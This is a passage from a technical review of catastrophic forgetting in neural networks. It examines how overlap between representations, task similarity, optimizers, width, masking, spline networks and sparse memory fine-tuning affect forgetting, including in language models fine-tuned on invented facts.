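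In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022), Lee, Sarao Mannelli, Saxe and colleagues proposed an explanation for the peak. They named their hypothesis after the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark that people whose only tool is a hammer are tempted to treat everything as a nail. While learning the first teacher, one of the student's two hidden units specializes and the other stays almost idle. The student could learn the second teacher without forgetting the first by leaving the specialized unit alone and using the idle one. But gradient descent only adjusts the weights to reduce the current error, so it doesn't necessarily do this.

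What happens depends on the similarity of the teachers:

- With unrelated teachers, the specialized unit barely moves, because it is of little use for the new task. The idle unit learns the second teacher.
- With identical teachers, the specialized unit moves at first and then returns to its old weights. The idle unit stays mostly idle.
- With moderately similar teachers, the specialized unit is useful enough for training to adjust it, but not close enough to serve both tasks. Training changes both units, and the student loses part of the first task.

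Two trends combine to produce the peak at moderate similarity. Immediately after the switch, the specialized unit changed faster the more similar the teachers were, and the idle unit changed more slowly. But completely reusing the specialized unit did less damage as similarity rose. Forgetting requires both a tendency to reuse that unit and damage from reusing it, and only moderately similar tasks produce much of both. The factors c² and 1 − c² in the two-input model trade off in a similar way.

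The researchers then looked for the same behaviour in a network that classified images of clothing. They controlled how similar the two tasks were by blending the second task's images and labels with those of the first. They measured each hidden unit's importance by switching it off and recording how much the error increased. The first task depended mainly on one or two units, and the more similar the second task was, the more it tended to depend on the same units.

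The mechanism is clearest in a student network with only two hidden units, one of which specializes almost completely. Larger networks may instead reuse groups of units, a possibility Lee and colleagues left for later work. Their results show why idle capacity alone may not prevent forgetting. A network can overwrite a used unit even when another is free, because changing the used one reduces error faster.

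Alternating between examples from both teachers, a usual remedy for forgetting, also worked less well when the teachers were moderately similar, and the student still learned poorly. Erasing all its weights at the switch and then training on both teachers gave better results on both tasks, so what the student had already learned was a worse starting point than random weights.

### Image tasks and the layers that change

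The image experiments in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* gave the first clear evidence that forgetting in deep networks peaks when tasks are moderately similar. Earlier results were less consistent. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2013 study found that task similarity affected forgetting, but the effect varied with the network's activation function.

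The initial results of the 2020 experiments seemed to contradict each other. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, and then learned to distinguish either two other kinds of object or two kinds of animal. It forgot less of the first task when the second was also about objects. In another, the network first learned two kinds of animal and two kinds of object together, and then two new kinds of object. It forgot the original objects more than the animals.

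The explanation depends on how similarly the network represents the images, not on how similar they look to people. A network trained only on objects hasn't learned to separate animals from them, so it treats animals as moderately similar inputs that need different answers. A network trained on both has learned to separate them, so new objects interfere less with what it already learned about animals.

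The researchers tested this by adding a third answer, "other", to the first task, with images from classes that appeared in neither task. This made the network more likely to represent unfamiliar images differently from familiar ones, and it forgot less. They also blended the second task's images and labels with those of the first in varying proportions, and forgetting was worst at an intermediate blend. When the tasks are very similar, the second contains much of the first task's material, so training on it partly repeats the earlier training.

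In a third test, the network learned six broader categories, three of animals (large carnivores, medium mammals and small mammals) and three of objects. The researchers then replaced the animals in the medium and small mammal categories, for example foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons. The network forgot large carnivores more than it forgot the three object categories, although none of these four had changed.

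In a separate experiment, the researchers manipulated overlap directly by freezing a network's features, so that only the final weights could learn, and rotating the second task's features away from those of the first. The more they rotated them, the less the network forgot. When the two sets of features were orthogonal, the final weights still changed greatly, but the network's answers on the first task stayed the same. Large weight changes therefore don't cause forgetting if they are orthogonal to the first task's features.

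The paper also located the forgetting within the network. In the main experiments, three common types of image network learned five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and then the other five. The researchers compared each layer's activations before and after the second task, using a score from 0 to 1 for how similar they were. Layers near the input changed little, while those near the output changed a lot. Resetting the last few layers to their earlier weights restored much of the lost accuracy, but resetting the first few did not. (Lee and colleagues' 2021 paper reports this finding the wrong way round.)

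Much of the information about the old classes was still in the network. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier to recognize the old classes from the network's internal activations after forgetting, with these results:

| Accuracy on the first five classes | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
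| New linear classifier, after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Linear classifier on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The last row rules out the number of activations as the only reason the classifier did well. After forgetting had occurred, the classifier relied less on activations from the final layers and more on those from earlier ones. As with savings in the arithmetic network, poor retention did not mean the old knowledge had disappeared.

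The layer results only partly fit the frozen-feature model. In the model, only the final weights learn, but in the experiments the activations of several late layers also changed. The pattern also may not hold for every architecture. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* tracked a vision transformer, a different type of image network, through five two-class tasks. As training went on, its earlier layers represented the old tasks' important features more distinctly, whereas previous work suggested there would be no change. The researchers call this result tentative because the experiment was small.

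The same paper identifies conflict over shared features as the worst case. This conflict also explains why forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, because very different tasks share few features and very similar tasks use them in the same way. In a small artificial model, the paper found more forgetting when every task activated all the features but depended on only some of them than when each task had its own features.

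### When the intermediate peak disappears

Recent theory suggests that the effect of task similarity on forgetting depends on the amount of feature learning. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) extends the analysis of very wide networks from lazy learning to "rich" learning, in which the features change substantially. It finds that a high degree of feature learning helps only when tasks are highly similar, so the best amount depends on how much the tasks differ. As similarity changes, a network can move from an effectively lazy state with little forgetting to a rich state with a great deal.

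Rich learning can also change the overlap. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) reviews evidence, some of it from people who learned one task, then another, then returned to the first. The human data suggest that rich learning can give similar tasks overlapping codes and partly separate the codes of moderately related ones. A learner that did this well could avoid some of the interference the two-input model predicts, because its c would not be fixed in advance.

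In another experiment, forgetting did not peak at intermediate similarity. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) describes a network that learned one task, then four others, and finally a target task that shared some classes with the first. The fewer classes the two tasks shared, the more the network forgot. The paper's upper bounds on forgetting are consistent with this, since making a later task less similar never lowers them. But they only limit how bad forgetting can be, so actual forgetting could still fall while the bounds rise. Shared classes also give the network more practice on part of the first task, which would reduce forgetting regardless of any change in activation overlap.

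In sequences of two similar tasks and four dissimilar ones, forgetting also increased the later the second similar task came after the first. Extra practice alone would not obviously explain this, because later practice should leave the old material better remembered at the end.

Unrelated tasks can also hurt performance on the new task, which a retention score doesn't measure. Shan and colleagues found that when each task has its own output weights, sufficiently dissimilar tasks left old knowledge intact but made the network fail on new examples of the latest task. Lee and colleagues' 2021 study found nearly the reverse, with students eventually learning the second task best when the teachers were almost unrelated. Their students saw a fresh example at every step and so could not overfit, whereas the failure Shan and colleagues describe comes from overfitting a limited set of examples.

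## Do deep networks with less overlap forget less?

Networks with less overlap often forget less, but the link is clearer when researchers control the overlap than when they only measure it. Networks that differ in overlap usually differ in other ways that could also explain the difference in forgetting. In the simplest direct test, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* rotated one task's features away from another's, which reduced forgetting, as French's account predicts. But those features were frozen, and in networks that learn their own features, most methods of reducing overlap change something else as well.

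### Four measures that disagree

In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton compared four measures: retention, relearning (savings), activation overlap and pairwise interference. They calculated overlap by averaging the products of two items' activations, whereas French used the minimum of the two. Pairwise interference is positive when a training step on one example increases the error on another, and negative when it reduces that error.

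They applied these measures to networks trained with four optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. SGD with momentum also carries over some of the previous changes, as French did in 1991. RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, and Adam combines RMSProp with momentum.

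In the main test, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units learned to tell handwritten ones from twos, then threes from fours, and then repeated both tasks. Training moved to the next task once the network's running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps, and the network received no task label. The table ranks the optimizers from 1 (least forgetting or overlap) to 4.

| Measure | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
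|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 2 | 3= | 1 | 3= |
| Relearning | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Pairwise interference | 1 | 3= | 2 | 3= |
| Activation overlap | 1= | 1= | 3 | 4 |

RMSProp had the best retention but the second-highest overlap. Momentum fits French's explanation just as poorly, since it tied for the lowest overlap and the worst retention. Ashley and colleagues concluded that overlap alone cannot be the cause of forgetting, and advised against using it as the only measure.

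Measures of retention and relearning also gave conflicting results, and savings could be negative, meaning that relearning a task took longer than learning it the first time. With SGD, the network needed about 106 steps to master the first task and only 52 to relearn it, but with Adam it needed 83 steps the first time and 136 the second.

The other tests gave no clearer support for the overlap explanation. On pictures of clothing, retention was below 0.1% with every optimizer, too low to rank them. The researchers also used two simulated control problems, each a single task. In the one with a double pendulum, momentum produced the most overlap but tied for the least pairwise interference.

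### What the average leaves out

These results are good evidence against using average overlap to compare optimizers. They are weaker evidence against French's mechanism, partly because Ashley and colleagues averaged over all 780 pairs of 40 images, ten of each digit. Only 400 of those pairs combine an image from the first task with one from the second. Another 180 contain two images of the same digit, which can share units harmlessly because they need the same answer. A network that represented all images of the digit 1 alike would therefore get a higher overlap score.

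Averaging also hides damage concentrated in a few pairs of tasks. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) describes a robot-control network that learned ten tasks in sequence, with some rehearsal of old data. Across three task orders, two of the ten tasks accounted for more than half of the total forgetting. The researchers suggest that two tasks conflicted because the objects were close together and both instructions mentioned a bowl, so the network represented the tasks similarly although they needed different movements. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, so one bad pair would barely change the average.

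The overlap score also depends on the size of the hidden activations, which had no upper limit in these networks, unlike those of French's sigmoid units. Doubling every hidden activation and halving every output weight would leave the network's answers unchanged but multiply its overlap score by four. If the hidden patterns then stayed fixed, fully correcting an error on B would shift the output for A by the same amount as before, because that shift depends on the dot product of the hidden patterns for A and B divided by the dot product of B's pattern with itself. An optimizer could therefore get a high overlap score just by producing larger activations.

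The optimizer also affects how much forgetting a given overlap causes. French's argument fits plain SGD, in which every weight has the same learning rate. RMSProp in effect gives each weight its own rate r_j, so a step on B moves the output for A by e Σ_j r_j A_j B_j. This amount can differ between two networks with identical hidden patterns. Momentum complicates this further because each weight change also depends on earlier examples.

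The amount of training differed too. RMSProp needed about 100 steps to master the second task, SGD 121, Adam 162 and momentum 192. Retention followed the same order, apart from a tie for last place, so the networks that spent less time on the new task remembered more of the old one. However, less interference could explain both results if it also makes networks learn faster.

Pairwise interference agreed better with retention and relearning, but that doesn't make it a better explanation, because it measures the damage itself, one step at a time. It therefore already includes the output error and the optimizer's effect.

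*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* avoids part of the scaling problem by measuring a feature's strength separately from its overlap. The experimenters activated one known feature at a time and recorded the resulting hidden pattern, w_i. Its length is the feature's strength. Its overlap is

S_i = Σ_{j≠i} (w_j · v_i)²

where v_i is w_i scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the other features. If every other feature is orthogonal to feature i, the overlap is 0.

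Newly learned features were especially fragile when their overlap was high, but a strong feature could lose slightly less strength as overlap rose. Overlap also increased when fewer features were active in each input, because the network packed more features into shared directions. Sparse data therefore don't guarantee separate representations. The network rehearsed old examples throughout, and the analysis tracked changes in feature strength instead of accuracy, so it doesn't show how much ordinary forgetting the overlap would have caused.

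### Pretraining and scale

Pretraining can reduce overlap without a special step to separate representations. At the 1993 workshop, Hetherington described networks that were first trained on many items similar to those they would later learn in sequence. According to *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, these networks then represented new items with less overlap between them than untrained networks did. It also reports that forgetting, as measured by savings, almost disappeared.

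This result doesn't establish that lower overlap was responsible. A network that has already learned the general pattern tends to make smaller errors on new items, and interference depends on the product of error and overlap. If pretraining halved both, a training step would cause a quarter of the interference, and forgetting scores alone could not show how much each reduction contributed.

*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found that large pretrained image networks and transformers also resisted forgetting much better than networks trained from scratch. Another abstract of the study, *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Dyer and Lewkowycz, 2022), adds that this resistance improved systematically with the size of both the model and the pretraining data.

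*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reviews two explanations for results like these. Ramasesh and colleagues suggested that hidden representations become more orthogonal as models grow, which would extend French's account to large networks. Mehta and colleagues also found that larger models forget less. They proposed that pretrained weights lie in flatter regions of the loss landscape, where a given change in the weights increases the error less.

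The two explanations are closer than they sound. Let g_A be the gradient of the output for an old item A, which lists how sensitive that output is to each weight. If the network has mastered A and new training then changes the weights by a small amount Δw, the squared error on A becomes approximately

(g_A · Δw)²

This is small if g_A is short, meaning the error surface is flat in every direction. It is also small if g_A is orthogonal to Δw, meaning old and new items depend on different combinations of weights. A large pretrained model could benefit from both, and its retention score would not show which mattered more.

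The type of pretraining may also matter. The same review reports that pretraining without human labels was fundamental to reducing forgetting, while supervised pretraining hurt performance. The amount of pretraining alone is therefore a poor predictor of forgetting.

### Width

Width is easier to isolate than pretraining because researchers can vary it while starting every network from random weights. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) did this on two sets of tasks. One used handwritten digits rotated by five angles. The other divided 100 classes of small photographs into 20 tasks and was task-incremental, which normally means the network receives a task label. The table compares the narrowest and widest networks. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

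| Tasks | Width | Average forgetting | Accuracy just after learning each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 32 units per layer | 36.9 | 95.5% |
| Rotated digits | 2,048 units per layer | 26.7 | 96.6% |
| Photographs | Standard | 37.3 | 81.1% |
| Photographs | Eight times standard | 29.4 | 87.5% |

The wider networks also became more accurate on new tasks, so they did not forget less simply because they had learned less. On the digits, widening the network helped about as much as giving the narrowest network a store of 125 or 250 old examples. Making the networks deeper either did not help or made forgetting worse.

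Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that capacity cannot be the whole explanation. They compare a linear model with one layer of weights to a linear network with two. Both can compute exactly the same functions, but on some pairs of tasks the two-layer network can forget while the single-layer model forgets nothing.

For example, training the single-layer model on one input has no effect on its output for an orthogonal input, but the first layer of the two-layer network may turn orthogonal inputs into hidden patterns that overlap. If the first layer's weights are random, the cosine between the two patterns is typically about 1/√n for n hidden units, or 0.18 for 32 units and 0.02 for 2,048. The hidden patterns are therefore closer to orthogonal in the wider network.

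This argument doesn't carry over completely to the networks in the experiments, because their hidden units cannot have negative activations. In a very wide random layer of such units (without biases), two orthogonal inputs still produce patterns with a cosine of about 0.32, and adding more units doesn't lower it. Width alone therefore doesn't give each item its own units, which makes it easier to understand why a larger hidden layer didn't help in Murre's older simulations.

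The researchers measured gradients, not activation patterns. In wider networks, the gradients of later tasks were closer to perpendicular to those of the first task. This fits the broader version of French's account, in which overlap includes all the weights that two items share. But the researchers computed each task's gradient at the weights the network had reached after learning that task, whereas interference depends on both gradients at nearly the same weights. The angles are therefore only indirect evidence of the damage done during training.

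Later work raises doubts about how general the benefit is. The networks in this experiment trained on each task for only five epochs. *The Importance of Being Lazy* cites earlier research finding that longer training can remove the advantage of scale. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that training to high accuracy increased average forgetting, because the networks had more accuracy to lose. It also found that weights still changed substantially in networks wider than those used in practice. Practical networks are therefore too narrow to get the protection that theory predicts for extremely wide networks, whose features stay almost fixed.

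### Competing units and task masks

Researchers have often tried to reduce overlap directly by making hidden units compete. In a local winner-take-all layer, units form small groups, and only the most active unit in each group passes on its activation. This resembles French's sharpening, but the competition happens whenever the network processes an input and needs no extra training step. A 2013 study reported that such layers resisted forgetting, but it trained only one network per method on one pair of tasks.

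Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, ran a broader comparison. They used three pairs of tasks:

- the same digits with their pixels in two different orders
- reviews of two kinds of product
- product reviews and digits

For each pair they tried four types of hidden unit, each with and without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units for each training example. They tested 25 random settings for each combination and plotted error on the old task against error on the new one. They gave the networks no task label and did not measure overlap.

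Winner-take-all units had no general advantage. On the product reviews, with ordinary training, they gave the worst results of all eight methods on both the old and the new task. Dropout gave the best results on all three pairs, both for learning the new task and for retaining the old one. It often worked best with larger networks, but on the two dissimilar tasks it usually worked best with smaller ones, so extra capacity cannot fully explain its success.

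Local competition may do little to reduce overlap. If units compete in pairs, half of them are active for any item. If the winners for two unrelated items are independent, the same unit wins in half of the pairs, so the items share half of their active units. This is the same proportion as in the ordinary layers Murre described. Larger groups would reduce it, but French's results on voting records had already shown that very sparse representations can backfire.

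Researchers can separate tasks more reliably by choosing which units each task can use. In 2018, Masse, Grant and Freedman combined context-dependent gating, which makes different units available in different contexts, with a method for stabilizing important weights. If each task can use a random fifth of a layer, two tasks share only about 4% of the layer. But this gating requires a signal identifying the current task, and a unit used by only one task cannot help with the others.

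To keep that benefit, Kaushik, Gain and colleagues (2021) propose an "optimal overlap" hypothesis in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting and Remembering in Continual Learning with Optimal Relevance Mapping*. They argue that unrelated tasks should overlap less and similar tasks more. French's context biasing followed much the same principle for individual items, since it separated two patterns only when their answers differed. Kaushik and colleagues apply the principle to weights. Their network learns a nearly binary mask for each task, which selects the weights that matter for that task. Later tasks can use these weights but cannot change them.

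The method outperformed the methods it was compared with on every reported benchmark. On 20 tasks made from small photographs, it averaged 80.0% accuracy, against 42.7% for elastic weight consolidation, a standard method that discourages changes to important weights. In the main tests, the network received task labels during training, but at test time it tried every mask and chose the one with the strongest output. Another version used a statistical test to detect task changes during training, and its reported accuracies on three benchmarks were essentially the same.

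These scores are better evidence for using masks than for the hypothesis. Kaushik and colleagues don't report whether similar tasks ended up sharing more weights, or compare networks with different amounts of sharing. They write that nothing forces the masks apart, yet their training objective penalizes overlap between masks. They also protect old weights completely, which could prevent forgetting even if the amount of overlap were far from ideal. It is also unclear how much the method hinders new learning, because average accuracy over all tasks doesn't show whether later ones suffer as protected weights accumulate.

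### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks allow a more direct test because overlap is easier to define in them. Each connection has an adjustable curve instead of the single weight used in an ordinary network. The curve is a spline, built from short pieces, so training on one input value changes only the pieces near that value.

Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, define the support of a curve for a task as the range of values over which it contributes to the network's output. For an earlier task i and a later task j, the overlap Δ_ij is the greatest length that their supports share on any one curve. They then derive the bound

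F_i ≤ C Σ_ℓ N_ℓ L_ℓ Δ_ij

where F_i is the increase in error on task i, C is the largest possible error, N_ℓ reflects the number of curves in layer ℓ, and L_ℓ limits how steep those curves can be. If the overlap is zero on every curve, forgetting is zero. This is French's claim about non-overlapping patterns, applied to parts of curves instead of units.

The bound guarantees perfect retention when there is zero overlap. It is only an upper limit on forgetting, so overlap doesn't necessarily cause forgetting. Standard versions of these networks also add a smooth base function to each spline, which is active over almost the whole range of values, so true zero overlap is hard to achieve.

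The researchers tested the bound on addition, using much the same sequence of tasks as McCloskey and Cohen, from the ones and the twos up to the fives. Each sum shows which task it belongs to, so the network needs no separate label. A finer grid divides each curve into shorter pieces. The table shows averages over four pairs of consecutive tasks. The overlap figures are the reported forgetting divided by the reported ratio of forgetting to overlap.

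| Grid size | Mean forgetting | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Forgetting fell along with overlap, as French would expect. Rahman and colleagues call the relationship linear because the ratio between the two stayed roughly constant. But the twelve overlaps all lie between 0.50 and 0.68, a narrow range for testing linearity. From the coarsest grid to the finest, forgetting fell by 30% and overlap by only 18%. A finer grid also gives the network more adjustable parameters, which might reduce forgetting on their own.

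A second analysis covers a wider range of overlap by adding up each task's overlap with all later tasks. This total varies almost fivefold, while the ratio of forgetting to total overlap stays between 0.15 and 0.18. The fit is closer, but the total grows with the number of later tasks, and almost any theory predicts more forgetting after more new training.

The network forgot almost nothing on binary addition, but more because the tasks share a rule than because its curves are local. It processed two bits and a carry at a time, and while it learned the ones, its error on all the later tasks fell as well. Little was left to correct when training on those tasks began.

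The advantage was less reliable on harder problems. In the image tests, the network had to choose among all the classes without a task label. The spline-based network retained more than an ordinary one on small photographs, especially with few tasks, but it retained less on the more varied Tiny-ImageNet pictures.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the inputs can vary. In their formula, the expected overlap is at most a multiple of r^(d_i + d_j), where d_i and d_j are the dimensions of the two tasks and r is the radius of a curve's active region. This limit grows with dimension only if r is greater than 1. With r = 0.5, adding dimensions would lower it. Measured forgetting did rise on larger and more detailed images, but the formula can't explain why without assuming that r is greater than 1.

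They also tested the approach on language models using LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices. Replacing those matrices with spline-based versions improved retention in 22 of 32 comparisons after five rounds of factual edits. But the spline versions had about nine times as many trainable parameters, and the researchers did not measure overlap in these models. In both the image and language-model experiments, they reported accuracy only on earlier tasks, so the results do not show whether the approach made new tasks harder to learn.

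### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Sparse memory fine-tuning comes closer to isolating the effect of shared parameters in a language model. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one feedforward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model reads it, and a value, which contributes to the output. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model reads 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups. Like Kanerva's, this memory uses a small fraction of its locations for each input, but the model learns the keys and values from errors.

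Reading few slots is not enough to prevent forgetting, because some of them serve many purposes, such as predicting grammar. The method therefore trains only the slots that are unusually specific to the new material:

1. Count how often the current batch of text reads each slot.
2. Compare this with how many batches of general text read the same slot.
3. Rank the slots by a score that favours frequent use now and rare use elsewhere.
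4. Update the values of the highest-ranked slots and freeze everything else.

The score comes from document retrieval, where it is known as TF-IDF:

score_i = (c_i / Σ_j c_j) × log((N + 1) / (n_i + 1))

Here c_i is the number of times the current batch reads slot i, N is the number of background batches (1,000 in the main experiments), and n_i is how many of those batches read the slot. If all 1,000 read it, the logarithm and the score are both 0. If 100 read it, the logarithm is about 2.3, and if none do, it is about 6.9.

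In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with each batch made up of paraphrases of a single fact. Its score on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. It needed a sample of text representing the knowledge to be protected, but no task labels or task boundaries.

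The most informative comparison for French's hypothesis holds the number of trained slots constant. Lin and colleagues ranked slots either by the full score, which accounts for how often other text uses each slot, or by use in the current batch alone. With 500 slots, the model learned about equally well under both rankings but forgot more under the batch-only ranking. With 50 slots, the rankings differed more on both old and new material. Forgetting therefore depended on which slots training changed as well as on how many. Training all the slots that the batch read also caused more forgetting, with no clear gain in learning.

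The method reduces overlap in the updates without reducing overlap in the representations. Ignoring the processing after the memory, suppose that the model gives slot i a weight of p_i(A) when it reads an old item and p_i(B) when it reads a new one. A training step on B then shifts the output for A in proportion to

Σ_{i in T} p_i(A) p_i(B)

where T is the set of slots that training may change. This is French's dot product, restricted to those slots. The model still reads all the other shared slots when it answers. In this respect the method is closer to Kortge's novelty rule, which changed the pattern used for learning and left the activations alone, than to activation sharpening.

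The sparse method used SGD in the headline figures, while the others used AdamW, a version of Adam, which complicates the comparison. But Lin and colleagues had first used AdamW for every method, and sparse updates still caused less forgetting. The memory layer alone doesn't explain the result either, because fine-tuning all the weights of the memory model caused much worse forgetting. The researchers counted how often the model used each slot on general text, but they did not report how forgetting varied with measured overlap.

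In later tests on a smaller model, sparse memory finetuning more clearly limited new learning. For *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters and trained it on medical exam questions. Each step could update at most 512 of the 16,384 slots in each of three memories. They also tried another ranking rule, KL, which compares a slot's share of reads in the batch with its share in general text. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

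| Method | Medical questions correct | Perplexity | Trivia questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory, KL ranking | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Sparse memory, TF-IDF ranking | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

With the KL ranking, the model kept almost all its old performance but gained only about half as much on the medical questions as it did with LoRA. With the TF-IDF ranking, it learned almost nothing and so forgot little. When the researchers replaced the model's original feedforward layers with memories instead of adding memories beside them, accuracy on the trivia questions fell by five to eight points, so keeping the original layers was an important part of the protection against forgetting.

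The best ranking rule also depends on the training material. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers found that TF-IDF preserved old knowledge better when the model learned from one set of trivia questions, while KL worked better with another. Rarity in general text therefore predicts only imperfectly which slots old knowledge depends on.

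Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of local updates from that of the extra training that prepares the memory layers. They also don't report results for LoRA or full fine-tuning stopped at the same 2.5-point gain. Stopping there might have caused less forgetting than the complete runs did. Lin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by varying the learning rate and the size of the updates for each method. Their sparse method still caused less forgetting at comparable levels of new learning.

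## Does overlap explain forgetting in today's transformers?

Overlap explains much of the forgetting that occurs when a language model is trained on new facts about things similar to those it has already learned about. But whether the model loses an old answer also depends on the errors that the new training corrects. In one image model, forgetting continued while the measured overlap hardly changed.

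Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens and use attention to pass information between them. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which is the transformer's version of French's hidden-layer pattern. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples, usually without the text it was first trained on.

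### Invented places with familiar names

Fine-tuning a language model on facts it doesn't know can make it fail questions it used to answer correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using simple questions such as which country a place is in. They asked a model each question under 20 different prompts, then trained it on 8,000 facts it had always got right and 8,000 it had never got right. They tested the trained model on other facts it had always got right.

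Accuracy on these old facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unfamiliar facts. When training included only familiar facts, accuracy stayed high, so the new facts caused the loss rather than fine-tuning itself. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters, and two models with 7 and 8 billion gave similar results. All three are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

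To find out which new facts cause forgetting, the researchers invented places and assigned each one a real country at random. In one version, the names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both versions. Accuracy on the old facts fell by 39 points after the model learned a million places with recombined names, but by 0 to 4 points with identifiers, however many facts it learned.

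This result counts against the capacity account, which holds that the model forgets because new facts compete with old ones for limited storage. If that were the cause, a million identifiers should do about as much damage as a million names. A rough calculation also suggests that the model is unlikely to be full. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than eight bits, so the answers for a million places take fewer than eight million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion weights.

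In the behavioural account, the cause is a habit of guessing. Fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, even those it has no basis for answering, and so may teach it to guess in general. This should happen with either kind of name. The experiment rules out a habit that spreads equally to all questions, but a model could still learn to guess only about things that look like place names. Behaviour and similarity would then both be part of the explanation.

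A graded test with 10,000 facts clarifies the role of similarity. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each name-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured similarity as the average cosine between the last-layer hidden states of invented places and real cities.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
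| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This experiment supports French's explanation better than a comparison of optimizers or network sizes can, because the researchers set the overlap in advance and kept the training procedure the same. But it does not separate the effect of overlap in the hidden states from the effect of overlap in the input. "Bergadena" contains tokens that also occur in real names, so training on it directly changes weights that the model uses to read those names. A cleaner test would use names that share no tokens with real place names but produce similar hidden states.

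The researchers also paired the places with real countries, invented countries or identifiers, but the type of answer made little difference. With a million facts, the model lost 38 to 41 points when the places had name-like names and about 4 when they were identifiers. But the test varied only what the new answers looked like, not whether they agreed with what the model had already learned. Learning "Bergadena is in Italy" might cause less forgetting about Bergamo than learning "Bergadena is in Greece".

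### Why similar names do damage

Kaplan and colleagues explain the results with a simplified model of memory that stores each fact by pairing a key with an answer. The key k is the hidden state for the place, and the answer is a direction u in the same space. After a small training step on new place j, the score of answer y for old place h changes by

δ = η [u_y · (u_a − ū)] (k_j · k_h)

where η is the learning rate, u_a is the direction of the new place's correct answer, and ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The factor in square brackets comes from the output error, and the last factor is the overlap between the two keys. This is the same product of error and overlap as in French's one-layer network, extended to many possible answers. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, and raises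 it more the closer the two keys are.

A small rise doesn't change the model's answer. Milan's country becomes wrong only when "Greece", or some other answer, overtakes "Italy". If m is the original lead of the right answer, the model gives

chance of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where g is a decreasing function, d is the number of dimensions in the hidden state, and S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. More facts and more overlap both increase S, which would explain why the damage from name-like places grew so much with scale.

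The formula also predicts that a model will lose its less secure facts first, since their lead is smaller. Accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts the model had got right under only some of the prompts, compared with 13 on those it had always got right. But accuracy on facts it had barely learned started at about 15 to 17% and ended at about 14% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4 or 5% when the model trained only on familiar facts. Interference from new facts cannot explain the larger loss, because that training included none. The researchers suggest that training on familiar facts may make barely learned ones harder to retrieve.

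The formula also fails to account for the identifiers if the cosines in the table are the relevant overlaps. For a million identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45, S is at least 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S cannot exceed 10,000, even if every overlap were 1. The identifiers should have caused more forgetting, but they caused at most 4 points and the name-like places caused 10.3. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the formula ranks conditions correctly, but it ranks these two in the wrong order.

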